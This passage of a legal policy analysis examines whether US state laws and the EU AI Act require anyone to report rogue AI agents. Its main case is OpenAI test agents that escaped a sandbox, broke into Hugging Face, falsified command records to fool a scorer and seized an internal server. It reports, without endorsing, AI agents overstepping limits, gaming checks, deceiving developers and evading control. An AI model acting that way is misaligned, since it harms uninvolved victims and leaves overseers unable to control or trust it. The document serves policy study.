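Very few modifiers will reach these figures. A third of 10^25 is about 3.3 × 10^24, which is more than the whole of Kimi K2's original training run. The threshold for modifying Kimi K2 would be about 10^24, and fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens would take roughly one five-thousandth of that. Someone who exceeded the threshold would become a provider, but their model would still be well below the level at which systemic risk is presumed, so they would not have to report incidents under Article 55. The Commission set the thresholds high to avoid burdening people who make small changes. But a small change can remove a model's refusals, so the amount of computing is a poor measure of whether a modification has made an agent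 more dangerous.

Slaughter and May notes that if a modifier becomes a provider, the original provider may still have duties. Both companies could then file reports. That seems better than each assuming the other will report, but the original provider may know nothing about what the modifier did.

Under the state laws, someone who steals a model has no duty to report, because the thief didn't train it. Only the developer could owe a report about a stolen copy or a copy that the model made of itself. The state laws' lists of critical safety incidents include unauthorized access to weights and their exfiltration, but only where someone is hurt. In the EU, the provider of a model already on the market would remain its provider after a theft. If the stolen model was unreleased, the developer's duty depends partly on the act's exemption for research before release. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't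 Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that models they never release publicly may still fall under the act.

### Developers abroad and models nobody can identify

The EU's rules explicitly cover foreign developers. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". Before placing a model on that market, a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, which gives the AI Office someone to contact.

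A developer can try to avoid the EU's reporting duty by excluding the EU from its model's permitted uses. If another company then builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company becomes the provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. But if an individual ignores the terms and sets up an agent on a server in Germany, there may be no product and no company to take over that duty.

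Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the state laws as applying to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world. New York's text supports a broad reading because it covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". An agent that rented a server in Manhattan might therefore bring its model within the law even if the developer did no business in the state. California and Illinois put no comparable geographic limit on incident reporting. But a reporting duty would have little effect on a foreign developer that ignored it and had no staff or assets in the United States.

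A developer that is willing to report an agent still has to know that the agent is running on its model. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took a week to realize this. None of the state laws requires every developer to search its logs when someone announces an attack by an unidentified agent. California requires large frontier developers to publish a description of how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but the statute doesn't specify what that process should include.

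From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers operating in New York or Illinois must file a disclosure statement naming three contacts, and the state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The list will make it easier for an official investigating an unexplained attack to ask each company to check its records. It would cover the largest companies but not smaller frontier developers or anyone whose models fall below the threshold.

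Even an outsider who identifies the model may be unable to tell whether a reporting law covers it, because many developers don't publish their training compute. The EU's AI Office is better placed to find out because, since 2 August 2026, it has had the right to request information and documents from providers and to obtain access to their models for evaluation, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

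### Whether compute is the right test

The case for compute thresholds is largely practical. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but considers a threshold the best approach for now. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of training data into one number, which a developer can estimate before training starts. A test based on capabilities would need agreed ways to measure them, and the developer might not know the result until the model was finished. A high threshold also spares small firms. California's legislature wanted to learn of serious risks from the most advanced models while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

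Critics disagree about whether the thresholds cover too many models or too few. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the EU's figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months, so it could end up covering many that are no longer among the most advanced. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. A comment quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons raises the opposite concern, that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has shown that developers can reach frontier capabilities with less compute. Raising the threshold to exclude ordinary models would make this second problem worse.

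For rogue agents, missing capable models seems the more serious danger. The risk depends on whether a model can find passwords, exploit security flaws and keep itself running, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. But the agents traced so far came from major developers, so the legislature's judgment that the largest models deserve attention first still looks reasonable. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions, which is one way to notice if that changes.

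As developers use more computing power to train models, the state laws will cover more models without being amended. Crowell & Moring reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Models already released below the threshold will stay below it unless someone trains them enough to cross it, even though better software for running agents can make them more useful.

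## People who find an agent they did not build

The person who finds a rogue agent may have no connection with the company that trained its model. None of the four AI laws requires a hosting company, a hacked organization or a security researcher to report an agent, whatever it has done. Businesses that use someone else's AI product have no such duty yet, although the EU will place a limited one on some of them from December 2027. A developer's employees have no personal duty, because the duty falls on the company. Any of them can report voluntarily, and a hacked organization may have to report the break-in under cybersecurity or data breach laws that don't mention agents.

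### How an outsider's sighting becomes reportable

Developers have to report only on their own models, so an outsider's sighting leads to a mandatory report only if it reaches a developer the law covers and that developer recognizes the model as its own. The event must also be serious enough to count, but this rarely matters until someone knows whose model it was.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, shows how much a well-equipped victim can do alone. The company used AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, when this would usually take days. It could describe how the attacker got in, but not which model the agents used, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. If it was open-weight, there might have been no developer with any record of the attack.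 KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that OpenAI provided the missing information days after Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its own.

Victims also have good reasons not to share their evidence. Hugging Face first tried to analyze its logs with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, and saw a benefit in keeping attacker data and stolen credentials on its systems. A victim that sent raw logs to every frontier developer would lose that benefit. Some providers, which Hugging Face did not name, did receive parts of the attack record in the blocked requests, within days of the attack. Their filters flagged the material as possible misuse, but nothing suggests that anyone checked whether it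 matched the provider's own agents.

The state laws give outsiders a way to contact developers. When a frontier developer releases a new model in California, it must publish a report that includes "a mechanism that enables a natural person to communicate with the frontier developer", according to AGORA's copy of SB 53. This applies to smaller frontier developers too, and New York and Illinois have the same rule. But the developer doesn't have to reply or search its logs when someone writes. The requirement also doesn't apply to a developer that has only used its frontier models internally, because it takes effect when a model is released. And the outsider still has to guess which developer to contact.

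A message to the developer is more useful if it gives times, server addresses and samples of what the agent did, because the developer can compare these with its own records. Such a message may also help to show later what the developer knew and when, which affects the reporting deadline.

### Voluntary reports to the states

SB 53 requires Cal OES to run a reporting channel for both developers and members of the public. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a single online portal where both can file confidentially. The statute doesn't limit "a member of the public" to Californians, so the volunteer who cleaned up the German wiki could presumably have used the portal.

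The form must cover the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. A developer can answer these from its own records. A hosting company can give a date and describe an oddly behaving machine, but it may not know whether a frontier model was involved, let alone whether the developer was using that model internally. An outsider could still file a report and write that the model is unknown. But the channel is for critical safety incidents, so most sightings in which nobody has been hurt fall outside its stated purpose.

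Cal OES "shall review" reports from developers but only "may review" those from the public. There is a reasonable case for the difference, since anyone can use a public form, and an office obliged to study every complaint about a chatbot might have little time for serious reports. But nobody has to read reports from victims or bystanders, who were often the first to notice something in the incidents of 2026. The yearly summaries that begin in January 2027 will also cover only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so an incident described in an unread public report may not appear even as an anonymous number.

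SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to pass a report from a member of the public to the company whose model may be involved. The statute lists who California's authorities may share reports with, and developers are not on the list. An official could apparently still call a few companies to ask them to check their logs, but would be doing so on their own initiative.

New York will have nearly the same arrangement from 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires the state's new office to provide a channel for the public, with the same four points, and states that the office "may review" what it receives. Large frontier developers must name contacts, so the office will at least know whom to ask. The Illinois General Assembly's text gives both the emergency management agency and the attorney general discretion over public reports. The first yearly summaries are due in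 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois, later than California's.

### Complaints and alerts in the EU

Unlike California's law, the AI Act doesn't create a channel for the public to report incidents. Under Article 85, any person or organization with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the act can complain to a market surveillance authority. But a complaint has to be about a breach of the law, and an agent can go rogue without its provider having broken any rule that an outsider could identify. Article 89 separately lets companies that build products on a general-purpose model complain about the model's provider, but they must give reasons and name the provider's point of contact.

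The scientific panel has a stronger tool, the "qualified alert" under Article 90, which it can send to the AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission can then investigate the model. This looks like the best EU route for a sighting of an agent that has not yet caused harm, because the panel needs only to suspect a risk. However, an outsider can't require the panel to act, and an alert must identify the provider's point of contact, so the procedure would be hard to use for an agent of unknown origin.

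### Business users and the Code of Practice

The AI Act defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system professionally. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the Commission's draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the deployer can't reach the provider, or gets no answer within 24 hours, the provider's reporting duties pass to the deployer, according to the law firm Freshfields (*EU AI Act Unpacked 30*).

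This rule suits the problem of recognition well, because it requires the person who sees an incident to tell the company that can investigate it directly, and gives someone else the duty if that company does not respond. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, it takes effect only when the other postponed high-risk rules do. It will cover only high-risk systems, so a company might have to report a rogue hiring agent but not a rogue agent that ran an online shop. The amended text from Osborne Clarke confirms that people using AI for purely personal purposes have no deployer duties.

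The rule also doesn't help when a stranger's agent breaks in. Neither the victim nor a hosting company that only rented out a server is using the agent, so neither is a deployer. In sighting C, where an agent keeps working after its user has left, the deployer is that user, who is no longer watching.

For general-purpose models, the nearest equivalent is in the voluntary Code of Practice. It asks providers to consider looking for serious incidents outside their own logs, in sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. It also encourages them to make it easier for users, companies that build on their models and other third parties to report relevant information to the provider or the authorities. A provider that followed this advice closely would have had reason to study Hugging Face's announcement the day it appeared.

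The Code puts no duty on the outsiders. Their earlier warnings may still appear in an official report because, according to act legal, a provider's report should include patterns from its monitoring that may be connected with the incident, such as data on near misses.

### Employees who know more than the authorities

A developer's employees may see signs of a rogue agent weeks before anyone outside does. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to prevent, or retaliate for, disclosures by a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. Failing to report a critical safety incident would be such a violation. If the company didn't have to report the event, the employee must rely on the catastrophic risk ground, which requires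 a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That includes a member of the safety team but may not include an engineer who looks after servers and finds agents leaving each other messages on one of them, which is roughly how OpenAI's staff came across the problem in the spring. The protection also leaves out independent contractors, outside evaluators, and anyone who works for the hosting company or the victim. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

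The whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident more broadly. Its definition covers all foundation models rather than only frontier ones, and it includes theft of weights that leads to property damage or injury. But the definition only determines which employees are covered, so it does not by itself let them disclose incidents that their company can keep private. Their disclosures must still concern a catastrophic risk or a violation, although the risk can come from any of the company's foundation models.

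SB 53 protects employees only when they disclose to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't name Cal OES, the press or outside researchers. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three employees over disclosures to outside evaluators, and SB 53 wouldn't cover disclosures like these. A covered employee who used Cal OES's public form would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

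Employees outside the safety team can also still use that general law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. It could therefore protect an engineer who reports an unlawful failure to notify Cal OES, but the engineer would have a weaker case for protection after disclosing an alarming agent that the company had no duty to report.

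Large frontier developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for disclosures, send whoever reports monthly updates on the investigation, and share disclosures with directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

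Illinois defines covered employees in the same way but also protects reports made to its emergency management agency, which receives developers' incident reports. Its act also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect good-faith reports of violations, according to the Illinois General Assembly's summary of the bill. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labor law provides much of the missing protection. That law covers former employees and many independent contractors, and it protects reports of violations and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. A contractor who saw a rogue agent might therefore be better protected in New York than under SB 53's special chapter.

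In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The directive protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. The AI Office opened an anonymous channel for such reports in November 2025. As with Article 85, a report must concern a breach of the law, so a worrying sighting alone may not qualify.

### What victims must report under other laws

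A hacked organization's duties usually depend on what it lost rather than on who or what attacked it. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that duties under the EU's AI Act depend on whether AI caused a failure, while those under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, depend on whether an essential service was compromised, whatever the technical cause. Data protection law and the American rules resemble NIS2 in this respect.

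| Law | Who must report, and when | What triggers a report | Would it record that an agent was responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | Companies in important sectors, including cloud and data center services: early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report about a month later | A significant incident, including one capable of causing severe disruption or considerable damage | Not as a required item. The final report must give the likely threat or root cause, so the victim can mention an agent there |
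| GDPR (EU) | Whoever controls the personal data, within 72 hours of learning of the breach | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Only if the victim mentions it when describing the nature of the breach |
| CIRCIA (US) | Covered critical infrastructure companies, within 72 hours of reasonably believing an incident has occurred, once a final rule is in force | A substantial cyber incident | Not as a required item. The victim must describe the attacker's methods and give any identifying details it has |
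| California's breach notice law | Businesses, to affected residents within 30 days, with a copy to the attorney general if more than 500 residents are affected | Unauthorized acquisition of certain unencrypted personal information | Only if the victim mentions it under the heading "What Happened" |

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) left the details to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and creates no reporting duty until a final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and later moved its target date for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026.

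NIS2 is the most likely of the four to produce an early report, because it covers incidents that could cause serious harm as well as those that already have. A cloud company in the EU might have to report an agent's break-in that no AI law would cover. But if an agent rents and pays for a server (sighting E), the hosting company would probably have nothing to report, because nobody has broken into it and its service is working normally.

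Hugging Face's announcement shows how these duties can leave an agent out of the official record. The company was still checking whether the attack had affected customer or partner data. It said it had reported the attack to law enforcement but mentioned no data protection, cybersecurity or AI authority. After a breach in 2024, it also told data protection authorities, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*. The difference may only mean that in July 2026 it had not yet found any personal data among what the agents took.

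Hugging Face could have written "autonomous AI agent" on any of these forms because it had worked that out, but the wiki moderator could not have, having seen only what looked like spam. Without a specific question about AI agents on the forms, authorities can't easily count such attacks or notice that several victims have met the same agent. None of the four laws requires the recipient to send its reports to the AI Office or to developers that might recognize their model. In California, an AI report may at least reach people who deal with other cyberattacks, because Cal OES places its AI reporting page under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center.

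Overlapping duties may reduce the number of AI incident reports. Taylor Wessing describes duplicate reporting as one of businesses' biggest concerns about Article 73. Article 73 partly addresses this concern. If another EU law already imposes an equivalent reporting duty, the AI Act requires some providers of high-risk systems to report only breaches of fundamental rights. They would report other harm under the other law, and that law's form may have no place to record the role of AI.

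The July attack entered one public record of AI incidents before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry dated 20 July in the organization's incident monitor, classified the attack as an AI incident because an autonomous agent had caused the breach. The entry has an AI-generated summary and no official force, and it exists only because Hugging Face chose to publish what it knew. Adding a question about suspected AI agents to existing cybersecurity forms would make such information depend less on the victim's choice. The answers wouldn't identify the model, but authorities could take them to the developers who could identify it.

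## What counts as a critical safety incident in California, New York and Illinois

A developer that recognizes a rogue agent as its own doesn't automatically have to tell a state about it. The event must also be a "critical safety incident", which the three state laws define as any of the following:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury (the weights category)
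- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized (the catastrophe category)
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury (the loss-of-control category)
- a frontier model's deception of its developer, under several further conditions (the deception category)

Only the deception category can cover an agent that has so far harmed nobody.

### The same definition in three statutes

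In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack and noted that all three laws define "critical safety incident" identically. The four categories match word for word in AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's text, apart from numbering, punctuation and an added "or". The definitions of catastrophic risk also match, except in how they write the numbers.

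New York adopted this wording only when it amended its act in 2026. When Governor Hochul signed the original act, she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Writing about the Illinois act, the firm calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and says they have in effect created a national standard.

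The shared wording could still come to mean different things in different states. New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules under the act, and could issue a regulation explaining what "loss of control" or "deceptive techniques" covers. DWT points out that Cal OES lacks such broad rulemaking power, so California courts would have to work from the statute. The California legislature's findings list loss of control among the dangers it had in mind, while New York's findings mention catastrophic risks without giving examples. California's statute also calls for a liberal interpretation that serves its purposes, which might widen a vague phrase but couldn't remove an express condition such as bodily injury.

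### Stolen weights and loss of control

The weights category describes sighting B, in which a developer finds a copy of its model's weights running on outside servers, whether a thief or the model itself made the copy. But the developer has no duty to report under this category until somebody dies or suffers a bodily injury as a result. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an online guide, notes that amendments to the bill added this condition. The version of this category in SB 53's whistleblower chapter also covers property damage, so the legislature seems to have left it out here deliberately.

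The weights and loss-of-control categories refer to "bodily injury" without requiring that it be serious or setting a minimum number of victims, so one person with a broken wrist would presumably be enough. The definition of catastrophic risk, by contrast, counts only deaths and "serious" injuries.

It may be harder to connect the injury to the weights. Suppose someone steals a model in March, and in November an agent running on the copy disrupts a hospital's computers, delaying a patient's treatment and causing lasting harm. The statutes don't limit the time between the theft and the injury, but the developer would have to learn of the disruption and work out that the agent was running on its model. It could also argue that the injury resulted from the thief's later actions rather than the theft. Between March and November, the developer could know that someone else had its weights without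 owing any of the three states an incident report.

None of the statutes defines "loss of control". John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, said at a California Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026 that the term has both technical and legal meanings. He said the relevant factors include whether a model is pursuing its assigned objective and whether people could contain its actions, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

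Those factors leave room for argument about the Hugging Face attack. The agents were trying to pass the test OpenAI had set them, and OpenAI could stop them once it understood what was happening. But for about two and a half days they attacked another company without anyone at OpenAI knowing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, calls this the company's "loss of control".

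The meaning of "loss of control" affects reporting only once somebody has died or been hurt. When an agent directing a warehouse robot injures a worker, the developer must report the injury if it resulted from a loss of control, but perhaps not if it resulted from an ordinary malfunction. The statutes give no test for telling the two apart.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that loss of control under SB 53 requires a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to 50 people, or of $1 billion in damage. That is roughly the test for catastrophic risk, whereas the loss-of-control category requires only one injury but doesn't cover property damage. An agent outside anyone's control could destroy $900 million worth of data without meeting either test, as long as it injured nobody.

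### Evading control and the catastrophic threshold

The state laws come closest to describing a rogue agent with the phrase "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". That phrase appears in the definition of catastrophic risk, not in the list of critical safety incidents, so evading control is not reportable by itself.

For a risk to count as catastrophic, the model must be doing one of three things:

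- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

A single incident of this kind must also threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer must contribute materially to it by developing, storing, using or deploying the model.

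A rogue agent will usually be doing at least one of the listed things, but usually not at the required scale. Property includes intangible property, so stolen cryptocurrency should count toward the $1 billion, and destroyed data probably would too. A fall in a company's share price does not count in California or New York. If an agent's attack reduced the victim's market value by $2 billion but cost $20 million to repair, only the $20 million would count.

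The definition also excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model didn't contribute materially to the harm. Every agent combines a model with other software, so a developer might blame the program that carried out the model's commands. That argument seems weak when the model chose the commands, but it is stronger in other cases, such as when a faulty program repeated a harmless command thousands of times.

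It is less clear when a catastrophic risk has "materialized". Arnold and Llerena take the catastrophe category to require harm above the threshold. This is the more natural reading, because a catastrophic risk is a risk of that much harm. But the category refers only to "harm resulting from the materialization" of the risk, so a broader reading could include an event that might have caused a catastrophe but caused less harm.

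The choice between these readings makes little difference when a loss of control kills or injures people, because the developer has to report the incident under the loss-of-control category anyway. It matters more for property. If an agent evaded control in a way that put $5 billion of property at risk but destroyed only $200 million of it, the developer would have to report the incident only if the broader reading applied.

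### An agent that steals $3 million

Suppose an agent running on a frontier model gets passwords to a cryptocurrency exchange and steals $3 million. It uses some of the money to rent servers from three hosting companies and ignores its user's instructions to stop. Nobody is hurt. The developer then discovers all this and identifies the model as its own.

If the agent uses the model through the developer's paid service, it hasn't accessed the weights, so the weights category doesn't apply. If it has copied the weights to its rented servers, that is exfiltration, but the exfiltration hasn't resulted in death or bodily injury.

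The agent has committed what would be theft if a person had done it, without meaningful oversight, and it has evaded its user's control. It therefore fits the definition of catastrophic risk in two ways, but $3 million is only 0.3% of $1 billion. The agent would have to carry out 334 thefts of this size to pass the threshold:

334 × $3 million = $1.002 billion

Even then, the developer could argue that these were 334 separate incidents, because the definition requires the damage to arise from a single incident. The agent doesn't fall into the loss-of-control category either, even if no one can control it, because it hasn't injured anyone.

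The remaining criterion is whether the agent deceived the developer. If the agent lied only to the exchange and the hosting companies, it did not. If it disguised its requests so that the developer's misuse filters wouldn't flag them, it might have. The developer would then have to decide whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the developer concluded that a theft of $3 million didn't demonstrate such a risk, it would have no duty to report the agent in any of the three states, even while the agent was still running and had money to spend.

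### Deceiving the developer

The deception category can require a report before an agent has done any harm, but only if several conditions hold at once.

The model must use "deceptive techniques", which none of the statutes defines. Arnold and Llerena call deception "notoriously hard to define", especially if it depends on what an agent intended or tried to obscure. An agent that leaves its sandbox through an unlocked route hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. If it also falsifies the log to hide how it left, the case for deception is much clearer.

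The deception category applies only when the deception is directed against the developer. An agent that deceives only its user falls outside it, even though the definition of catastrophic risk covers an agent that evades its user's control. An agent that opens accounts with hosting companies under false names also falls outside it. A rogue agent trying to keep itself running might often have to deceive users or hosting companies, but might never need to deceive the company that trained its model.

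The deception must serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Controls include sandboxes, blocks on internet access and account limits, and monitoring includes logs and automatic alarms. The category can hardly apply to sighting E, where an agent runs on a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, because the developer neither controls nor monitors that copy.

The behavior must also occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Developers sometimes test whether a model will deceive them, and without this exception they might have to report deception that the test was designed to elicit. The exception applies only to the deception category, so a developer would still have to report a loss of control during a test if it caused an injury, although Mission Local describes reportable incidents in general as ones that happen outside an evaluation.

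Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion apply again, but to harm that might happen rather than harm that has happened. The statutes don't specify a baseline for the increase. A developer could use the risk before the incident, the risk from earlier models or the estimate in its own safety assessments. Large frontier developers in California must publish how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Those capability thresholds would be a sensible baseline, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to use them for this purpose.

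### Did the Hugging Face attack qualify?

Arnold and Llerena published their analysis in July, soon after OpenAI disclosed its involvement. They quickly ruled out the weights, catastrophe and loss-of-control categories because the attack hadn't caused the harm those categories require. They then went through the conditions for deception and found some uncertainty about each. They wrote that the attack might meet one or more of the conditions, but that it was far less clear that it met them all.

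The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information, which is some evidence of deception. But they could also be seen as just using every available means to solve the task, and public reports in July did not show whether they had tried to hide what they did.

Accounts of the law differ mainly on the evaluation exception. KQED reported in July that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exception arguably did not apply. The test, ExploitGym, was designed to elicit hacking skills on set tasks in a controlled environment. To their knowledge, OpenAI had not designed it to elicit this kind of deception or contemplated an attack on a real company.

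Arnold and Llerena have the better argument. In the statute, "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls, and a test of hacking skills doesn't test for that. KQED itself notes that OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to "leave the building", which supports Arnold and Llerena's reading. KQED's reading would also exempt many of the tests in which developers run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards. It still has some merit, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and asked its models to break through security, so it could argue that attacking the sandbox was the requested behavior aimed at the wrong target.

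A harder case would be a model that escaped a test designed to elicit deception and kept deceiving its developer on the company's ordinary network. The exception covers the "context" of an evaluation, and the statutes don't specify whether that context ends when the model leaves the test environment.

Arnold and Llerena consider the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet. The ability to carry out cyberattacks on its own does raise the possible consequences of an agent's actions, but so do most improvements in AI models. The attack caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, which they considered far short of the mass casualties or scale of damage the statute describes.

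This is a good answer to anyone who relies on the agents' skill alone, because the condition would exclude very little if every gain in skill counted. But the agents also disregarded limits that OpenAI had set, many of them knowingly. A model that becomes better at hacking but stays within its limits does not increase the risk in the same way. The attack was also an unsupervised cyberattack and an evasion of the developer's control, both of which are listed in the definition of catastrophic risk. A developer could reasonably conclude that it had to report such an event, though the text doesn't clearly require a report.

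Arnold and Llerena also object that the category is hard to apply, because often nobody can tell without more information whether an incident involved deception or showed a greater risk to the public. Reporting is supposed to produce that information, but the developer needs it to know whether it must report. Since the developer holds most of the evidence, it makes the first judgment about its own model.

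### What the falsified records change

In late August, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research reported that some agents had falsified their records, running one command while appearing to run another. Arnold and Llerena had not known this. It is much stronger evidence of deception than the sandbox escape, because the agents were concealing what they did.

It is unclear whether the agents meant to subvert OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". The investigators thought the agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI could argue that a scorer measures performance and doesn't control anything. But the scorer belonged to OpenAI, and its staff would also use the falsified records to find out what the agents had done. A false record can defeat monitoring even if the agent wrote it only to improve its score. However, the statute refers to deception "to subvert"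 controls, which suggests that the purpose matters as well as the effect.

OpenAI's own account, also published after Arnold and Llerena's analysis, describes another act that may fit the deception category. In the RubyGem attack of 13 July, agents took over one of OpenAI's internal servers. The main victim was OpenAI itself, but the category doesn't require an outside victim.

The table below applies the conditions to the three acts separately.

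| Condition | Break-in at Hugging Face | Falsified records | RubyGem attack on OpenAI's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive techniques | Probably: stolen passwords and a malicious dataset | Yes: the record showed a different command | Probably: harmful code in a shared package |
| Against the developer | Doubtful: the direct target was Hugging Face | Probably: OpenAI ran the scorer | Yes |
| To subvert controls or monitoring | Doubtful for the break-in, stronger for the escape before it | Disputed: the apparent aim was a better score | Yes: it gave agents control of the server |
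| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit this | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable: an autonomous attack on a real company | Weak: the known cases were small trials | Arguable: agents regained access that OpenAI had tried to close off |

None of the three acts clearly meets every condition. The break-in is the best evidence of danger, but its direct target was another company. The falsified records are the clearest example of deception, but they are the least dangerous of the three. The RubyGem attack comes closest to meeting every condition, and whether OpenAI had to report it would depend mostly on how a court interpreted "materially increased catastrophic risk".

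The case for reporting is stronger if the acts count together. Different agents may have committed them, but the deception category refers to the actions of "a frontier model", not of a single agent. An internal research model carried out most of the attack, and a court could treat all the agents running on it as one model. The statutes don't address this, though developers now commonly run many agents on one model at once.

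Other 2026 incidents fit the category less well. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the August hearing that the company had searched about 141,000 of its test logs after the Hugging Face attack and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organizations. An outside partner running the tests had mistakenly left internet access open, while Anthropic had told the model that it had none. The organizations' names were very similar to those of the fictional targets. By her account, the models used access they already had and didn't escape from a sandbox, so there is little sign that they deceived Anthropic or subverted its controls. One of the models was not a frontier model, so SB 53 wouldn't have required a report about it in any case.

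The agents on the German wiki got around OpenAI's ban on writing to the web. But their efforts to outwit the wiki's moderator were not aimed at OpenAI, and thousands of unwanted wiki edits are weak evidence of an increased risk of catastrophe. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover this incident or those that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed.

### What California's officials concluded

At the hearing on 10 August, Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, who heads the homeland security division at Cal OES, whether the office had received any reports through its SB 53 portal. He did not answer yes or no, but said that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic to share information, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He had already told the committee that the state knew of the recent incidents from voluntary public disclosures rather than legally required reports.

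Snow did not explain how Cal OES had reached this conclusion. Bauer-Kahan then listed the law's thresholds for computing power and spending, and its thresholds of 50 deaths or injuries and $1 billion in damage. Neither mentioned deception, the only category under which OpenAI might have had to report. The hearing also took place before the METR investigators published their findings about the falsified records and OpenAI published its technical account. CalMatters' transcript therefore shows what Cal OES decided, but not whether it had considered the strongest argument against that decision. The decision also does not bind a court, and the attorney general, not Cal OES, decides whether to sue a developer for failing to report.

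OpenAI had not yet taken a public legal position. Lindsay told the committee that he couldn't give a "categorical legal or policy classification" of the incident until the company finished its investigation, and offered to discuss the question afterwards.

In a Mission Local article published on 9 September, a Cal OES spokesperson later gave a general reason for the law's narrow scope, saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair reason to leave out ordinary breaches. If a criminal tricks an AI company's employee into revealing a password, the incident may have nothing to do with the company's models, and a state office that received every such report could miss the important ones.

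That reason is less convincing for the Hugging Face attack. Snow himself had told the committee that the recent incidents differed from the cyber threats his office usually described because "there was no attacker" and no human had directed the intrusions. He called them the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models autonomously compromising the live systems of uninvolved businesses. A law could cover events like these without covering every security breach at an AI company.

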